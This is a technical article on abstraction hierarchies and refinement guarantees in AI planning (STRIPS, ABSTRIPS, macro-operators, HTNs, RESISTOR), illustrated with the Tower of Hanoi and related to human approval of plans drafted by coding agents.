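# Abstraction hierarchies and refinement guarantees in AI planning

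## Plans, operators and the refinement of an abstract plan

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. A hierarchical planner first finds a short abstract plan, which is correct when some of the problem's detail is ignored. It then adds the steps that the detail requires until it has a concrete plan, which is correct with all the detail included. Refinement means both this process and the more detailed plan it produces. An abstraction hierarchy is a series of versions of one planning problem, ordered from least to most detailed. Much of the theory concerns what a correct abstract plan implies about its refinements.

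Some coding agents now use a similar two-stage arrangement. In xAI's *Plan Mode*, the agent explores the code and drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose planning component can only read files. The user approves the plan or sends it back with comments, and after approval the agent carries out the steps with full access to its tools, including running commands. Anthropic describes an "auto mode" for its agent Claude Code, in which an engineer approves the plan and Claude then applies each change without asking again. Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code worked in a single turn, and found that the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

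Suppose a person approves a five-line plan and a machine carries it out in several hundred actions. A great many different action sequences would fit the same five lines, and the person presumably meant to allow some of them and would have objected to others. Telling them apart requires an exact account of what a plan is, what it means for a plan to leave out detail, and which longer plans count as carrying it out. Plans written in English don't come with such an account, but classical planning has had one for decades.

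### States, operators and correct plans

Most of the vocabulary comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed for a robot that moves about and pushes boxes. STRIPS represents the world as a collection of logical statements. An operator describes an action. It has a name with parameters, a set of preconditions that must hold before the action, and two lists of effects: an add list of statements that become true, and a delete list of statements that the planner can no longer assume are true.

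The two lists solved a practical problem. An earlier system by Green treated planning as theorem proving and needed a special axiom for everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, the axioms had to state that a box stays put while the robot crosses the room, and the program might have to prove this again after every move. Nilsson and Fikes instead adopted the convention that anything an operator does not list as changed stays the same. This greatly reduced the computation needed for planning. It also means that a proof of correctness is only as reliable as the operator descriptions, since the planner treats any effect the designer forgot to list as one that does not occur. Nilsson and Fikes asked readers to distinguish the operator, which the planner applies to a description of the world, from the routine behind it, which the robot executes in the world.

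Knoblock, in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, gives a leaner version with simple facts in place of general logical formulas. A state S is a finite set of facts. An operator consists of preconditions P, deletes D and adds A, and applying it to S produces a new state:

S′ = (S − D) ∪ A

A problem consists of an initial state S₀ and a goal G. A plan is a sequence of operators o₁, …, oₙ, which generates the states S₁, …, Sₙ. The plan is correct if each operator's preconditions hold in the state where it is applied (Pᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ for every i), and it solves the problem if the goal also holds at the end (G ⊆ Sₙ). The goal describes a state only partially, so a plan that reaches it may leave anything the goal does not mention in any condition.

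Finding such a plan can take a lot of computation. If about b operators apply in each state, a planner that looks for a solution of length L by trying sequences of operators has about b^L sequences to search. With three choices at every step, a 16-step solution is one of 3^16, or about 43 million, sequences. Doubling the length to 32 steps raises the number to nearly two quadrillion. A planner that recognises states it has already visited avoids some of this work. Nilsson and Fikes avoided more of it by considering only operators relevant to the difference between the current state and the goal, a strategy they took from the General Problem Solver. But better guidance at each step does not reduce the exponent, which is the length of the plan.

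### The two-disk Tower of Hanoi

A puzzle with two disks and three pegs, numbered 1 to 3, illustrates all of this and is small enough to check by hand. Both disks start on peg 1, with the small one on top, and must end on peg 3. Only one disk may move at a time, and the big disk may never lie on the small one.

The facts are SmallOn(x) and BigOn(x), for the peg that each disk is on. There are two operators:

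| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveSmall x to y | SmallOn(x) | SmallOn(y) | SmallOn(x) |
| MoveBig x to y | BigOn(x), SmallOn(z), where z is the third peg | BigOn(y) | BigOn(x) |

The small disk can always move. The big disk can move from one of the three pegs to another only when the small disk is on the remaining peg.

The initial state is {SmallOn(1), BigOn(1)} and the goal is {SmallOn(3), BigOn(3)}. The solution takes three moves:

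1. MoveSmall 1 to 2, which gives {SmallOn(2), BigOn(1)}.
2. MoveBig 1 to 3, which gives {SmallOn(2), BigOn(3)}.
3. MoveSmall 2 to 3, which gives {SmallOn(3), BigOn(3)}.

Each operator's preconditions hold in the state where it is applied, and the last state contains the goal, so the plan is correct. A planner that tried every sequence would find 2 legal sequences of one move, 6 of two moves and 16 of three, and exactly one of those 16 solves the puzzle. In the worst case, the planner applies 2 + 6 + 16 = 24 operators before it finds the three-move plan.

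### Ignoring the small disk

Now strike every fact about the small disk from the problem: from the states, from the goal and from both operators. MoveSmall is left with no preconditions and no effects, so it has no use. MoveBig x to y requires only BigOn(x). The goal shrinks to BigOn(3), and one step achieves it:

MoveBig 1 to 3.

This is the abstract plan. (There are other ways to leave detail out. The planner ABSTRIPS, for one, gives each condition a number, its criticality, which fixes the level of detail at which the planner starts to consider it.)

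The one-step plan fails once the small disk is restored, because MoveBig 1 to 3 requires SmallOn(2) and the small disk is on peg 1. The plan can still serve as a skeleton. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, describe refinement as solving "gap" subproblems, in which the planner keeps the abstract operators in order and searches for new operators to insert between them so that every restored condition holds where it is needed. To treat both ends of the plan the same way, they add a dummy operator at the start whose effects are the initial state and another at the end whose preconditions are the goal.

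In the puzzle this leaves two gaps. Before MoveBig, the planner must get from {SmallOn(1), BigOn(1)} to a state that contains SmallOn(2) and BigOn(1), which MoveSmall 1 to 2 achieves. After MoveBig, the planner must get from {SmallOn(2), BigOn(3)} to the goal, which MoveSmall 2 to 3 achieves. In sequence, the three operators form the original concrete plan.

The planner considers 2 abstract moves (the big disk can go to peg 2 or peg 3), then 2 possible moves in the gap before MoveBig and 3 in the gap after it. That makes at most 7 operator applications, compared with 24 without abstraction.

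The difference is much larger on longer problems. Bacchus and Yang assume that every gap takes about k operators to fill, which requires a search of about b^k, and that the planner can fill the gaps independently. Take the 16-step solution again, with three choices at each step. If an abstract plan of four steps leads to four gaps of four operators each, the planner needs a search of 3^4 = 81 for the abstract plan and 4 × 81 = 324 for the gaps, or 405 in all, compared with 43 million for the direct search. With four levels of abstraction, each of which doubles the length of the plan, there are 15 gaps of two operators and the total is 15 × 9 = 135. A 32-step solution, with one more level, takes 31 × 9 = 279. The work now grows roughly in proportion to the length of the plan, because a longer plan has more gaps but each gap stays the same length.

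These calculations rest on generous assumptions. If filling one gap spoils another, or if some gap is as hard as the original problem, the exponent rises back towards L. The calculations also leave out the possibility that an abstract plan cannot be refined, in which case the planner must return to the higher level and try another. Some search methods also gain less than others because, according to *Abstracting the tower of hanoi*, the benefit depends largely on how much of the detailed search space the planner would otherwise have explored. Breadth-first search explores all of it, and abstraction reduces that search exponentially.

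### Three guarantees

People who say that a detailed plan "follows from" an approved outline may mean any of three logically separate claims. Small changes to the puzzle show how the claims differ.

One claim is that an abstract plan has some refinement, meaning that it can be carried out. A hierarchy has what Bacchus and Yang call the downward refinement property if every abstract solution has a refinement whenever the problem has a concrete solution. The abstract plan MoveBig 1 to 3 has a refinement, as shown above. If the operators that put the small disk on peg 2 are removed, however, no sequence of insertions makes this plan work, because MoveBig 1 to 3 needs the small disk on that peg. The puzzle can still be solved in five moves: MoveSmall 1 to 3, MoveBig 1 to 2, MoveSmall 3 to 1, MoveBig 2 to 3, MoveSmall 1 to 3. That solution refines a different abstract plan, in which the big disk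 moves via peg 2. A planner that cannot refine the first abstract plan switches to this one, which a person who approved the first has not approved.

Another claim is that refinement preserves what the abstract plan achieved. In Knoblock's example, a house designer settles the layout first, then the framing, then the position of fixtures and outlets. This order is useful only if placing an outlet never forces a change to the layout. His formal version, ordered monotonicity, requires every refinement of an abstract plan to leave the facts established at the abstract level unchanged. The puzzle meets this requirement because MoveSmall has no precondition about the big disk, so a planner that inserts operators only to achieve restored conditions never has a reason to insert a second MoveBig.

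A hierarchy can preserve the abstract plan this strictly even when the plan cannot be carried out. If an abstract plan has no refinements, it is trivially true that every refinement leaves the abstract facts unchanged. This is the case for MoveBig 1 to 3 once the small disk cannot reach peg 2. Knoblock states that his property does not guarantee that a refinement exists. The downward refinement property does not imply Knoblock's property either. As Bacchus and Yang point out, it requires at least one well-behaved refinement of each abstract plan, but other refinements may disturb what the abstract plan had achieved.

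What a reviewer usually wants is a third thing, that every refinement has some property the reviewer cares about, whether or not the abstract plan contains any fact about it. Go back to the unmodified puzzle and compare the three-move solution with this one:

MoveSmall 1 to 3, MoveSmall 3 to 2, MoveBig 1 to 3, MoveSmall 2 to 3.

The four-move solution is longer but correct, and it refines the same abstract plan. No single operator can be removed without breaking it. The big disk still makes the same one move, so the refinement preserves everything the abstract plan achieved. However, the small disk now visits peg 3 before the big disk gets there. If the reviewer wants nothing to touch peg 3 until the big disk is in place, only the three-move solution meets that requirement, even though both refine the approved line, MoveBig 1 to 3. If peg 3 were a live server and the small disk were untested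 code, the reviewer would most want to know about this difference.

Approving the line MoveBig 1 to 3 guarantees that the big disk never rests on peg 2, because this is true of every refinement. No refinement keeps peg 2 empty throughout, since the small disk has to wait there while the big one moves. A reviewer who assumed that peg 2 would stay empty has approved a plan that cannot be carried out as they expected, and would need to know about the small disk to notice.

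In this early work, planning researchers studied guarantees of existence and preservation most closely, because they wanted to make planning faster. Knoblock (1991), in *Search reduction in hierarchical problem solving*, showed that hierarchical problem solving can reduce the size of the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, and identified assumptions sufficient for this reduction. Bacchus and Yang started by observing that hierarchies in practice often failed to deliver such gains and sometimes made the planner slower. If every abstract plan has a refinement, the planner never has to go back up a level and can discard the alternatives it passed over. If refinement preserves the abstract facts, the planner does not have to solve the same part of the problem twice. For either purpose, correct refinements are equally good apart from their length, and the detour over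 peg 3 counts as one wasted move.

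## Three kinds of planning abstraction: dropped conditions, merged states and combined actions

Removing every fact about the small disk produced the plan MoveBig 1 to 3. Planners can also leave out detail in other ways, and the choice determines how much of the finished plan an abstract step fixes. In *Hierarchical problem solving*, Knoblock (1993) sorted the abstractions then in use into abstract problem spaces, abstract operators and macro problem spaces. Later work added more, and the two-disk puzzle is small enough to try most of them.

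### Dropping conditions

A reduced model removes the chosen conditions from the states, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every operator. The one-step plan for the big disk comes from a reduced model. A relaxed model removes them only from preconditions, so operators keep all their effects, and the initial state and goal stay the same. ABSTRIPS uses relaxed models.

In the relaxed version of the puzzle, MoveBig x to y requires only BigOn(x), and MoveSmall has no preconditions at all. The goal still contains SmallOn(3), however, so moving the big disk is no longer enough. The shortest abstract plans have two steps, and this is one of them:

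1. MoveSmall 1 to 3.
2. MoveBig 1 to 3.

When the planner restores the missing preconditions, MoveBig requires the small disk to be on peg 2. The planner therefore inserts MoveSmall 3 to 2 before it and MoveSmall 2 to 3 after it. This produces the four-move solution in which the small disk moves to peg 3 before the big disk does. Approving the relaxed plan makes this detour unavoidable because the plan's first line requires it, but the detour is only one of several possible refinements of the reduced plan.

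Another two-step plan is MoveBig 1 to 3 followed by MoveSmall 2 to 3. Neither step puts the small disk on peg 2, but the planner accepts the plan because the abstraction drops MoveSmall's precondition. Refinement adds MoveSmall 1 to 2 at the start, which gives the three-move solution.

Both models fix which abstract operators appear in the plan and in what order. The relaxed plan also shows everything those operators change, while the reduced plan leaves out everything about the small disk. In both models, the planner may insert new operators before, between or after the abstract steps. Knoblock's definition of refinement requires each new operator to help, directly or through another operator, to achieve a precondition that the abstract level ignored. The new operator may still have side effects that undo something the abstract plan had established.

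Knoblock notes that both models are "theorem-increasing", a term from Giunchiglia and Walsh's 1992 general theory of abstraction. In planning, the relevant theorems are statements that some plan leads from the initial state to the goal. If such a statement is true of the original problem, it is also true of the abstract one, because a correct plan stays correct when its operators require less. However, the abstract problem may be solvable when the original is not.

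If a planner searches the whole abstract space and finds no plan, the original problem has no solution. Finding an abstract plan, however, does not prove that the original can be solved. Without MoveSmall, for example, the small disk could never leave peg 1 and the puzzle would be impossible, yet MoveBig 1 to 3 would still solve the reduced model. The relaxed model would reveal the impossibility in this case, because its goal still includes the small disk.

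### Merging states into groups

State aggregation treats several states as one. The puzzle has nine states, since each disk can be on any of three pegs. Striking the facts about the small disk merges them into three groups of three, one for each position of the big disk. Every reduced model merges states in this way, but a designer can also choose groups that no list of dropped facts would produce. For example:

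- The big disk is not on peg 3 (six states).
- The big disk is on peg 3 and the small disk is not (two states).
- Both disks are on peg 3 (one state).

Here the position of the small disk matters only after the big disk is in place. The abstract plan goes from the first group to the second and then to the third.

An outline of this sort fixes a series of checkpoints. The planner may insert any operators between one checkpoint and the next, and no particular operator has to appear. The three-move solution and the five-move solution, in which the big disk travels via peg 2, both pass through the groups in order, so approving the checkpoints allows either. Approving MoveBig 1 to 3 would exclude the longer route.

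The usual convention in planning is that an abstract step exists between two groups if an operator leads from some state in the first group to some state in the second. *Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* (2014) compares what formal verification and heuristic search require of an abstraction. In formal verification, a path between two original states must have a counterpart between their groups. In heuristic search, where the planner uses abstract distances as estimates, those distances must not exceed the real ones. An abstraction that follows either rule cannot hide a real solution, but it may still suggest a false one. Relaxed models obey the same rules without merging states. *A General Theory of Additive State Space Abstractions* (2011) accordingly lists "relaxing" a problem by dropping preconditions as a separate method from "homomorphic" abstraction, which merges states and carries their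 connections over to the groups.

Research on decisions under uncertainty uses a different convention. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) weights each original state within its group and computes the results of an abstract action as the weighted average of the results from those states. Of the three states with the big disk on peg 1, only one allows MoveBig 1 to 3. If the weights are equal and an impossible move leaves the disks where they are, the abstract model gives the move a one-in-three chance of success. But from the puzzle's starting position, the move always fails until the small disk has moved to peg 2.

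### Changing the language of the plan

Some problems have no suitable condition to drop. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, describe a counter that must go from 0 to 8 using an operator that adds 1. A single fact, value(X), represents the whole state, so the planner can either keep it and have no abstraction, or drop it and be left with a trivial problem that the empty plan solves.

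One proposal is to describe the counter as low for 0 to 3, medium for 4 to 7 and high for 8 to 11. The abstract plan then has two steps, from low to medium and from medium to high, and each takes four increments. If about b operators apply in each state, the search falls from the order of b^8 to the order of b^4. Any medium value completes the first step, so the planner can stop at 4.

In a second example, when each of three facts can change depends on the others. Getting from a state where all three are false to one where only the third is true takes five steps, but if any one fact is dropped, the shortest abstract plan has at most one step. That plan is correct at the abstract level but hardly helps with the five-step problem.

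Bergmann and Wilke built PARIS, a system in which the abstract plan can use entirely different facts and operators from the concrete one. PARIS learns abstract plans from concrete problems it has already solved, stores them and refines a suitable one when a new problem arrives. They tested it on planning the manufacture of parts on a lathe. A person must supply both the abstract language and the rules for translating states into it, whereas a program can derive candidate hierarchies for dropping facts from the operator descriptions alone. Bergmann and Wilke accept this loss of automation because it makes some problems manageable.

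The translation rules also matter for approval. A person's approval of "raise the level to medium" has a definite meaning only if the rules state which values count as medium. In a reduced model, the operator descriptions already contain the equivalent information.

### Combining actions into macro-operators

In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) defines a macro-operator as a sequence of a problem's basic operators that the problem solver treats as a single operator. He traces the idea to a 1968 paper by Amarel and its first implementation to STRIPS, which generalised and stored sequences from problems it had solved.

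Korf's main example was Rubik's Cube. Placing the remaining pieces usually requires moving some that are already in place, so a program can't achieve the subgoals one at a time and leave each alone afterwards. Even the 2 × 2 × 2 cube has 3,674,160 states. Korf tried four plausible measures of progress on it, such as the number of pieces in the correct position, and none correlated positively with the distance to the solution. Each of his macros may disturb finished pieces along the way, but by the end it restores them and puts one more in place.

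He arranged the macros in a table with one column for each subgoal. For the two-disk puzzle, such a table looks like this:

| Starting peg of the disk | Bring the small disk to peg 3 | Bring the big disk to peg 3, with the small disk already there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MoveSmall 1 to 3 | MoveSmall 3 to 2, MoveBig 1 to 3, MoveSmall 2 to 3 |
| 2 | MoveSmall 2 to 3 | MoveSmall 3 to 1, MoveBig 2 to 3, MoveSmall 1 to 3 |
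| 3 | nothing | nothing |

The small disk has to come first because its position determines whether the big disk can move. Korf found that the Tower of Hanoi imposes a complete order on its subgoals, whereas Rubik's Cube allows any order. He also showed that the tables stay small because the number of macros is the sum of the column sizes, while the number of states is the product of those sizes. Two disks need six entries for nine states, and ten disks need 30 entries for 59,049 states.

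The program solves the puzzle by looking up one macro per column of the table. It performs MoveSmall 1 to 3 and then the three moves in the top right cell, which gives the four-move solution again. The length of Korf's solutions is at most the length of the shortest solution times the number of subgoals, which is six moves here.

A macro fixes every basic move inside it, and the planner can't insert anything between them. A reviewer who reads only a summary of the macro's results may still miss a good deal. For example, the macro in the top right cell moves the big disk from peg 1 to peg 3 and has no net effect on the small disk. That summary is accurate, but it omits that the small disk leaves peg 3 and comes back. A reviewer who needs the small disk to stay on peg 3 must read the three moves.

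There is also no known efficient general algorithm for checking whether Korf's method suits a given problem. The method applies to problems he called serially decomposable, and *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* shows that recognising them is PSPACE-complete.

A planner can also combine macros with ordinary search. The macros connect selected states. The planner searches from the initial state to a nearby selected state, follows macros to one near the goal, and searches from there to the goal. According to Bergmann and Wilke, Korf showed in 1987 that abstraction can, in the optimal case, reduce the expected search time from exponential to linear.

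If each level of a hierarchy keeps one in nine of the states below it, eight levels reduce a problem with 3^16 (about 43 million) states to a single state. At each level, the planner examines about nine states before it finds one that belongs to the next level. It does this once from the start and once from the goal, so it examines about 8 × 2 × 9 = 144 states in total. A problem with 3^32 states needs 16 levels, and the planner examines about 288 states, so doubling the exponent only doubles the work. These figures are averages that assume the states kept at each level are evenly spread, and a particular starting state may be far from the nearest one.

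Bacchus and Yang exclude hierarchies of this type from their analysis of search complexity. Their formulas include one gap per abstract operator. With macros, the planner adds operators only at the head and tail of the abstract solution, so there are two gaps however long the solution is. The middle of the plan already consists of basic moves, so refining it can't fail.

### Hierarchical task networks

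In a hierarchical task network, the designer writes an abstract step as a compound task and lists the ways of decomposing it into smaller tasks. The planner chooses among the listed decompositions and repeats the process until only basic operators remain. The Tower of Hanoi has a well-known decomposition. To move n disks from peg x to peg y, where z is the remaining peg:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks from x to z.
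2. Move the largest disk from x to y.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks from z to y.

With two disks, this yields only the three-move solution. A planner that fills gaps may insert any operator that helps, but in a basic task network every operator must come from a decomposition the designer wrote. The designer can therefore keep the small disk off peg 3 until the big disk has arrived by leaving the detour out of the decompositions. Reduced and relaxed models offer no comparable way to exclude the detour while keeping the same operators.

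The same restriction can rule out a useful plan. If the small disk can't reach peg 2, the decomposition above fails, and the planner returns no plan even though the five-move solution exists. A theorem-increasing abstraction does the reverse, preserving every solution and adding false ones.

A compound task in its basic form has no preconditions or effects of its own, only a list of decompositions. Approving a task by name therefore means approving whatever decompositions are on the list. Research on high-level actions keeps the decompositions and adds a description of the states that an action can end in.

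### Bäckström and Jonsson's comparison

In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson compare such methods by representing each version of a problem as a graph, with states as points and operators as labelled arrows between them. An abstraction consists of a function that maps each original state to one or more abstract states and a relation that matches operators in one graph with operators in the other. They use the formal properties of the function and the relation to prove what must hold for every problem to which a method applies.

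Two of these results are relevant to refinement. Strong completeness means that if one original state can be reached from another, every abstract counterpart of it can also be reached. Strong soundness means that if an abstract state can be reached, so can every original state it represents.

| Method | Change to the problem | Result for every problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed model | Drops conditions from preconditions only | Strong completeness can fail |
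| Reduced model | Drops conditions everywhere | Strong completeness |
| Removing redundant operators | Removes operators whose work the others can do | Strong soundness |
| Ignoring delete lists | Operators make facts true but never false | Neither is derived |
| Explicit landmarks | Adds a record of the necessary subgoals achieved so far | Strong soundness |

The two methods with strong soundness don't hide any facts about the state. One leaves the states unchanged and the other adds information to them. Methods that shorten the description by dropping conditions do not have this guarantee.

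Bäckström and Jonsson were surprised that relaxed and reduced models differ, since the two definitions are nearly identical. The models differ because a relaxed model keeps facts that its preconditions ignore. In the puzzle, Bäckström and Jonsson's mapping gives the initial state three counterparts in the relaxed model, one for each position of the small disk, and an operator's effects may rule some of them out. In the reduced model, each original state has exactly one counterpart. The failure doesn't contradict the claim that relaxed models are theorem-increasing, because that property requires only that at least one counterpart can be reached.

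Refinement has three degrees, depending on how closely a concrete path must follow an abstract one. Trivial refinement requires only that the endpoints match. In weak refinement, the concrete path must also pass through a state from each abstract group in the right order, but it may begin at any state in the first group, even one the planner isn't in. Strong refinement requires a path from every state in each group to every state in the next, so the planner can't make a wrong choice along the way.

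All three definitions concern states, so they are more permissive than the gap-filling account. Suppose again that the small disk can't reach peg 2. The abstract path leads from "big disk on peg 1" to "big disk on peg 3", and the five-move solution begins and ends in the right groups. It therefore counts as a weak refinement, even though the big disk stops on peg 2. Under Bacchus and Yang's definition, the solution does not refine MoveBig 1 to 3, because it never performs that operator. A planner that didn't make the approved move could therefore still truthfully report that it had reached the approved checkpoints.

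Bäckström and Jonsson acknowledge that planners commonly refine sequences of operators, and their framework can represent this through the operator labels. They add that Holte and colleagues dismissed the approach in 1996 as inferior to refining sequences of states, but examined only the case in which each abstract operator must refine into itself.

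## Criticality levels in ABSTRIPS

*Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* (Sacerdoti, 1974) describes ABSTRIPS, a modification of STRIPS that mostly automates the choice of which preconditions a relaxed model drops first. The planner derives a hierarchy from the operator descriptions and then plans with it.

At level k, the planner enforces every precondition whose criticality is k or higher and ignores the rest. It starts at the highest level and works down until it enforces all preconditions. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) notes that an abstract plan is worth refining only if it bears some resemblance to a concrete one. ABSTRIPS therefore tries to postpone only preconditions that a few extra steps can satisfy.

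### Assigning the numbers

Sacerdoti's paper describes the assignment in vague terms, according to Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, who reconstructed the algorithm. It has four steps:

1. A person ranks the kinds of condition in the domain. The ranking may be partial, with some pairs left unordered.
2. ABSTRIPS finds the conditions that no operator can change, such as which rooms a door connects, and gives them the highest criticality.
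3. For each remaining precondition, ABSTRIPS assumes that everything ranked above it already holds and looks for a short plan that achieves it.
4. If there is no short plan, the precondition gets the next-highest criticality. If there is one, the precondition counts as a detail, and its place in the person's ranking determines its criticality.

The original test domain was the box-pushing robot of STRIPS. A cut-down version without boxes needs three operators:

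| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| GoTo door d | Connects(d, r, s), InRoom(r) | Adds Beside(d), deletes Beside for any other door |
| Open door d | Connects(d, r, s), InRoom(r), Beside(d) | Adds Open(d) |
| GoThrough door d, from r to s | Connects(d, r, s), InRoom(r), Open(d), Beside(d) | Adds InRoom(s), deletes InRoom(r) |

Suppose the person ranks Connects first, then InRoom, Open and Beside. The preconditions of GoThrough then receive these criticalities:

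| Precondition | Short plan, if everything ranked above it holds | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Connects(d, r, s) | None, because no operator changes it | 4 |
| InRoom(r) | None, because the robot may be many rooms away | 3 |
| Open(d) | GoTo d, Open d | 2 |
| Beside(d) | GoTo d | 1 |

ABSTRIPS also produces four levels in the full domain. The first contains the fixed conditions, and the second contains all the conditions about rooms. The second also contains some conditions about doors and about what the robot is next to, because ABSTRIPS finds no short plan for them in the operators where they occur. The third contains the other door conditions, and the fourth contains the remaining "next to" conditions. The same kind of condition can therefore have different criticalities in different operators.

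The second level tends to become crowded because it holds every changeable condition that lacks a short plan, however long a plan it needs. The planner may therefore have to do most of its work at that level.

### Planning from the highest level down

Three rooms lie in a row. Door A connects rooms 1 and 2, door B connects rooms 2 and 3, and both are closed. The robot is in room 1 and must get to room 3.

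- **Level 4:** GoThrough B. The planner checks only that door B leads to room 3, so it doesn't matter yet that the robot is in the wrong room.
- **Level 3:** GoThrough A, GoThrough B. The robot must now be in room 2 before it can use door B.
- **Level 2:** Open A, GoThrough A, Open B, GoThrough B.
- **Level 1:** GoTo A, Open A, GoThrough A, GoTo B, Open B, GoThrough B.

ABSTRIPS completes the plan at one level before moving to the next. Here each gap needs only one operator, so the planner never has to search for a six-step sequence. If it can't fill a gap, it backtracks to a higher level.

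Sacerdoti reported that this approach significantly increased problem-solving power on his examples. The gain depends on whether the conditions that pass the short-plan test are still easy to restore when the planner must restore several together.

### Details that interfere with each other

ABSTRIPS tests each precondition separately. Knoblock showed that the method therefore relies on an unstated assumption that the details are independent of one another. When they aren't, ABSTRIPS can slow the planner.

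Suppose a one-handed robot has to carry a box through a door that a strong spring pulls shut. It needs the door open and the box in its hand. Opening the door and picking up the box each require a free hand, and the hand must then keep hold of the door or the box. Letting go of the door closes it, and putting down the box frees the hand.

A robot holding the box can put it down and open the door, and a robot holding the door can let go and pick up the box. Each takes two steps, so both conditions pass the test and ABSTRIPS classes them as details, even though no sequence of actions makes them true at the same time.

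Suppose there is also a longer route through an open archway, so the problem has a solution. The planner first tries the shorter abstract plan through the door and detects the conflict only after searching the gap. It then has to return to the higher level. If the building has ten spring doors on ten short routes, the planner may fail this way ten times before it tries the archway.

A detail can also interfere with a goal. Suppose the robot must pass through a door to reach a room and finish there with the door closed. A relaxed model keeps both goals at every level but at first omits the condition that the door must be open for the robot to pass. The abstract plan may therefore close the door and then send the robot through it. When the planner restores the condition, it adds a step that opens the door, which undoes the goal of having it closed. It must then close the door again or look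 for another abstract plan.

The ABSTRIPS hierarchy slowed the planner PRODIGY on a robot problem with five goals: two boxes in given rooms, two doors closed and the robot in a third room. Without abstraction, PRODIGY solved the problem in 14.5 seconds and searched 259 nodes. With the hierarchy, it took 83.0 seconds and searched 1,631 nodes, though the solution was shorter, at 19 steps instead of 25. The hierarchy also made PRODIGY significantly slower over 200 randomly generated problems in the same domain.

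PRODIGY is a harsh test of the hierarchy, however, because it searches depth-first, pursuing one line of planning as far as it can before trying another. STRIPS, for which Sacerdoti designed the method, searches best-first and can leave an unpromising line sooner, so it would probably lose less time on a bad abstract plan.

### Computing criticalities by numerical simulation

The short-plan test requires some planning and a ranking supplied by a person. In *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues replaced both with arithmetic, aiming to reduce backtracking between levels.

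RESISTOR models the difficulty of achieving a condition as electrical resistance. An operator's preconditions act like resistors in series, since the planner must achieve all of them and their difficulties add up. Several operators that achieve the same condition act like resistors in parallel, since each offers another way to achieve it and lowers the total difficulty.

Let C(p, n) be the difficulty of achieving condition p with operators applied to a depth of at most n. At depth 0 the planner can only look the condition up in the initial state, and every condition has the same constant difficulty:

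C(p, 0) = a₀

The difficulty of an operator is the sum of the difficulties of its preconditions at the previous depth:

C(op, n) = Σ C(p, n − 1), over all preconditions p of op

The difficulty of a condition combines the initial state with all the operators that achieve it:

1 / C(p, n) = 1 / C(p, 0) + Σ 1 / C(op, n), over all operators op that achieve p

The program repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. It then sorts them and numbers the groups from 0 upwards. The value of a₀ does not affect the order, so it can be set to 1.

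Bundy and colleagues illustrate this with a printing domain. To print a file, someone must plug in the devices, turn them on and load the file onto a computer. A device must be plugged in and in working order before anyone can turn it on. At depth 1, both preconditions have difficulty 1, so the operator for turning a device on has difficulty 2 and PowerOn has difficulty 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.667. PluggedIn also falls to 0.667 at this depth. At depth 2, the operator therefore has difficulty 0.667 + 1 = 1.667, and PowerOn falls to 1 / (1 + 1/1.667) = 0.625.

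| Condition | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | Final value | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4 |
| Printed | 0.833 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 3 |
| PluggedIn | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 |
| PowerOn | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Loaded | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0 |

Only the order matters to the planner. PowerOn and Loaded differ by less than 0.01, but they still end up on separate levels.

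Bundy and colleagues proved two monotonicity properties of RESISTOR. Adding another operator that achieves a condition never raises the condition's value, and adding preconditions to the operators that achieve it never lowers the value. They also analysed how fast the values settle in a simplified domain where every operator has m preconditions and l operators achieve each condition. If l and m differ, the change from one round to the next shrinks geometrically, in proportion to the smaller of (l/m)ⁿ and (m/l)ⁿ, where n is the round number. If l and m are equal, the change shrinks as 1/n².

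### The four benchmarks

For the experiments, Bundy and colleagues gave different hierarchies to the same planner, ABTWEAK. They compared RESISTOR with two other programs that build hierarchies: Knoblock's ALPINE, and HIGHPOINT, in which Bacchus and Yang adjust ALPINE's hierarchies using estimates of how likely refinement is to succeed. ABSTRIPS itself was not among the competitors. Building the hierarchies took the following times, in seconds:

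| Domain | ALPINE | HIGHPOINT | RESISTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 0.01 | 7.79 | 0.06 |
| Robot and boxes, all doors openable | 0.01 | 22.32 | 0.18 |
| Computer hardware | 0.01 | 15.26 | 0.12 |
| Manufacturing | 0.01 | 13.33 | 0.68 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, all three programs produced the same hierarchy, with the largest disk at the top. In the robot domain with openable doors, the planner never had to backtrack, and the hierarchies performed about equally well.

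Locked doors made more of a difference. Bundy and colleagues locked two doors at a time and ran 120 problems with a limit of 2,000 nodes each. ABTWEAK exceeded the limit on eight problems with the RESISTOR and HIGHPOINT hierarchies and on nine with ALPINE's. It averaged 39.4 seconds on eight-step solutions with ALPINE's hierarchy and 29.0 with either of the others. A few problems with extensive backtracking accounted for all of ALPINE's poor average.

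When some doors were locked, HIGHPOINT moved the condition that a door is open to a higher level. RESISTOR had already placed it there when every door could be opened, and locking doors did not change its criticalities. Its formulas give every condition the same starting difficulty, so they don't account for which doors are locked. In this domain, the general structure of the operators happened to be a good enough guide to criticality.

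In the computer domain, ALPINE put PluggedIn at the bottom, and the planner often had to backtrack when a device turned out not to be plugged in. RESISTOR and HIGHPOINT avoided most of this backtracking, and RESISTOR did slightly better on larger problems.

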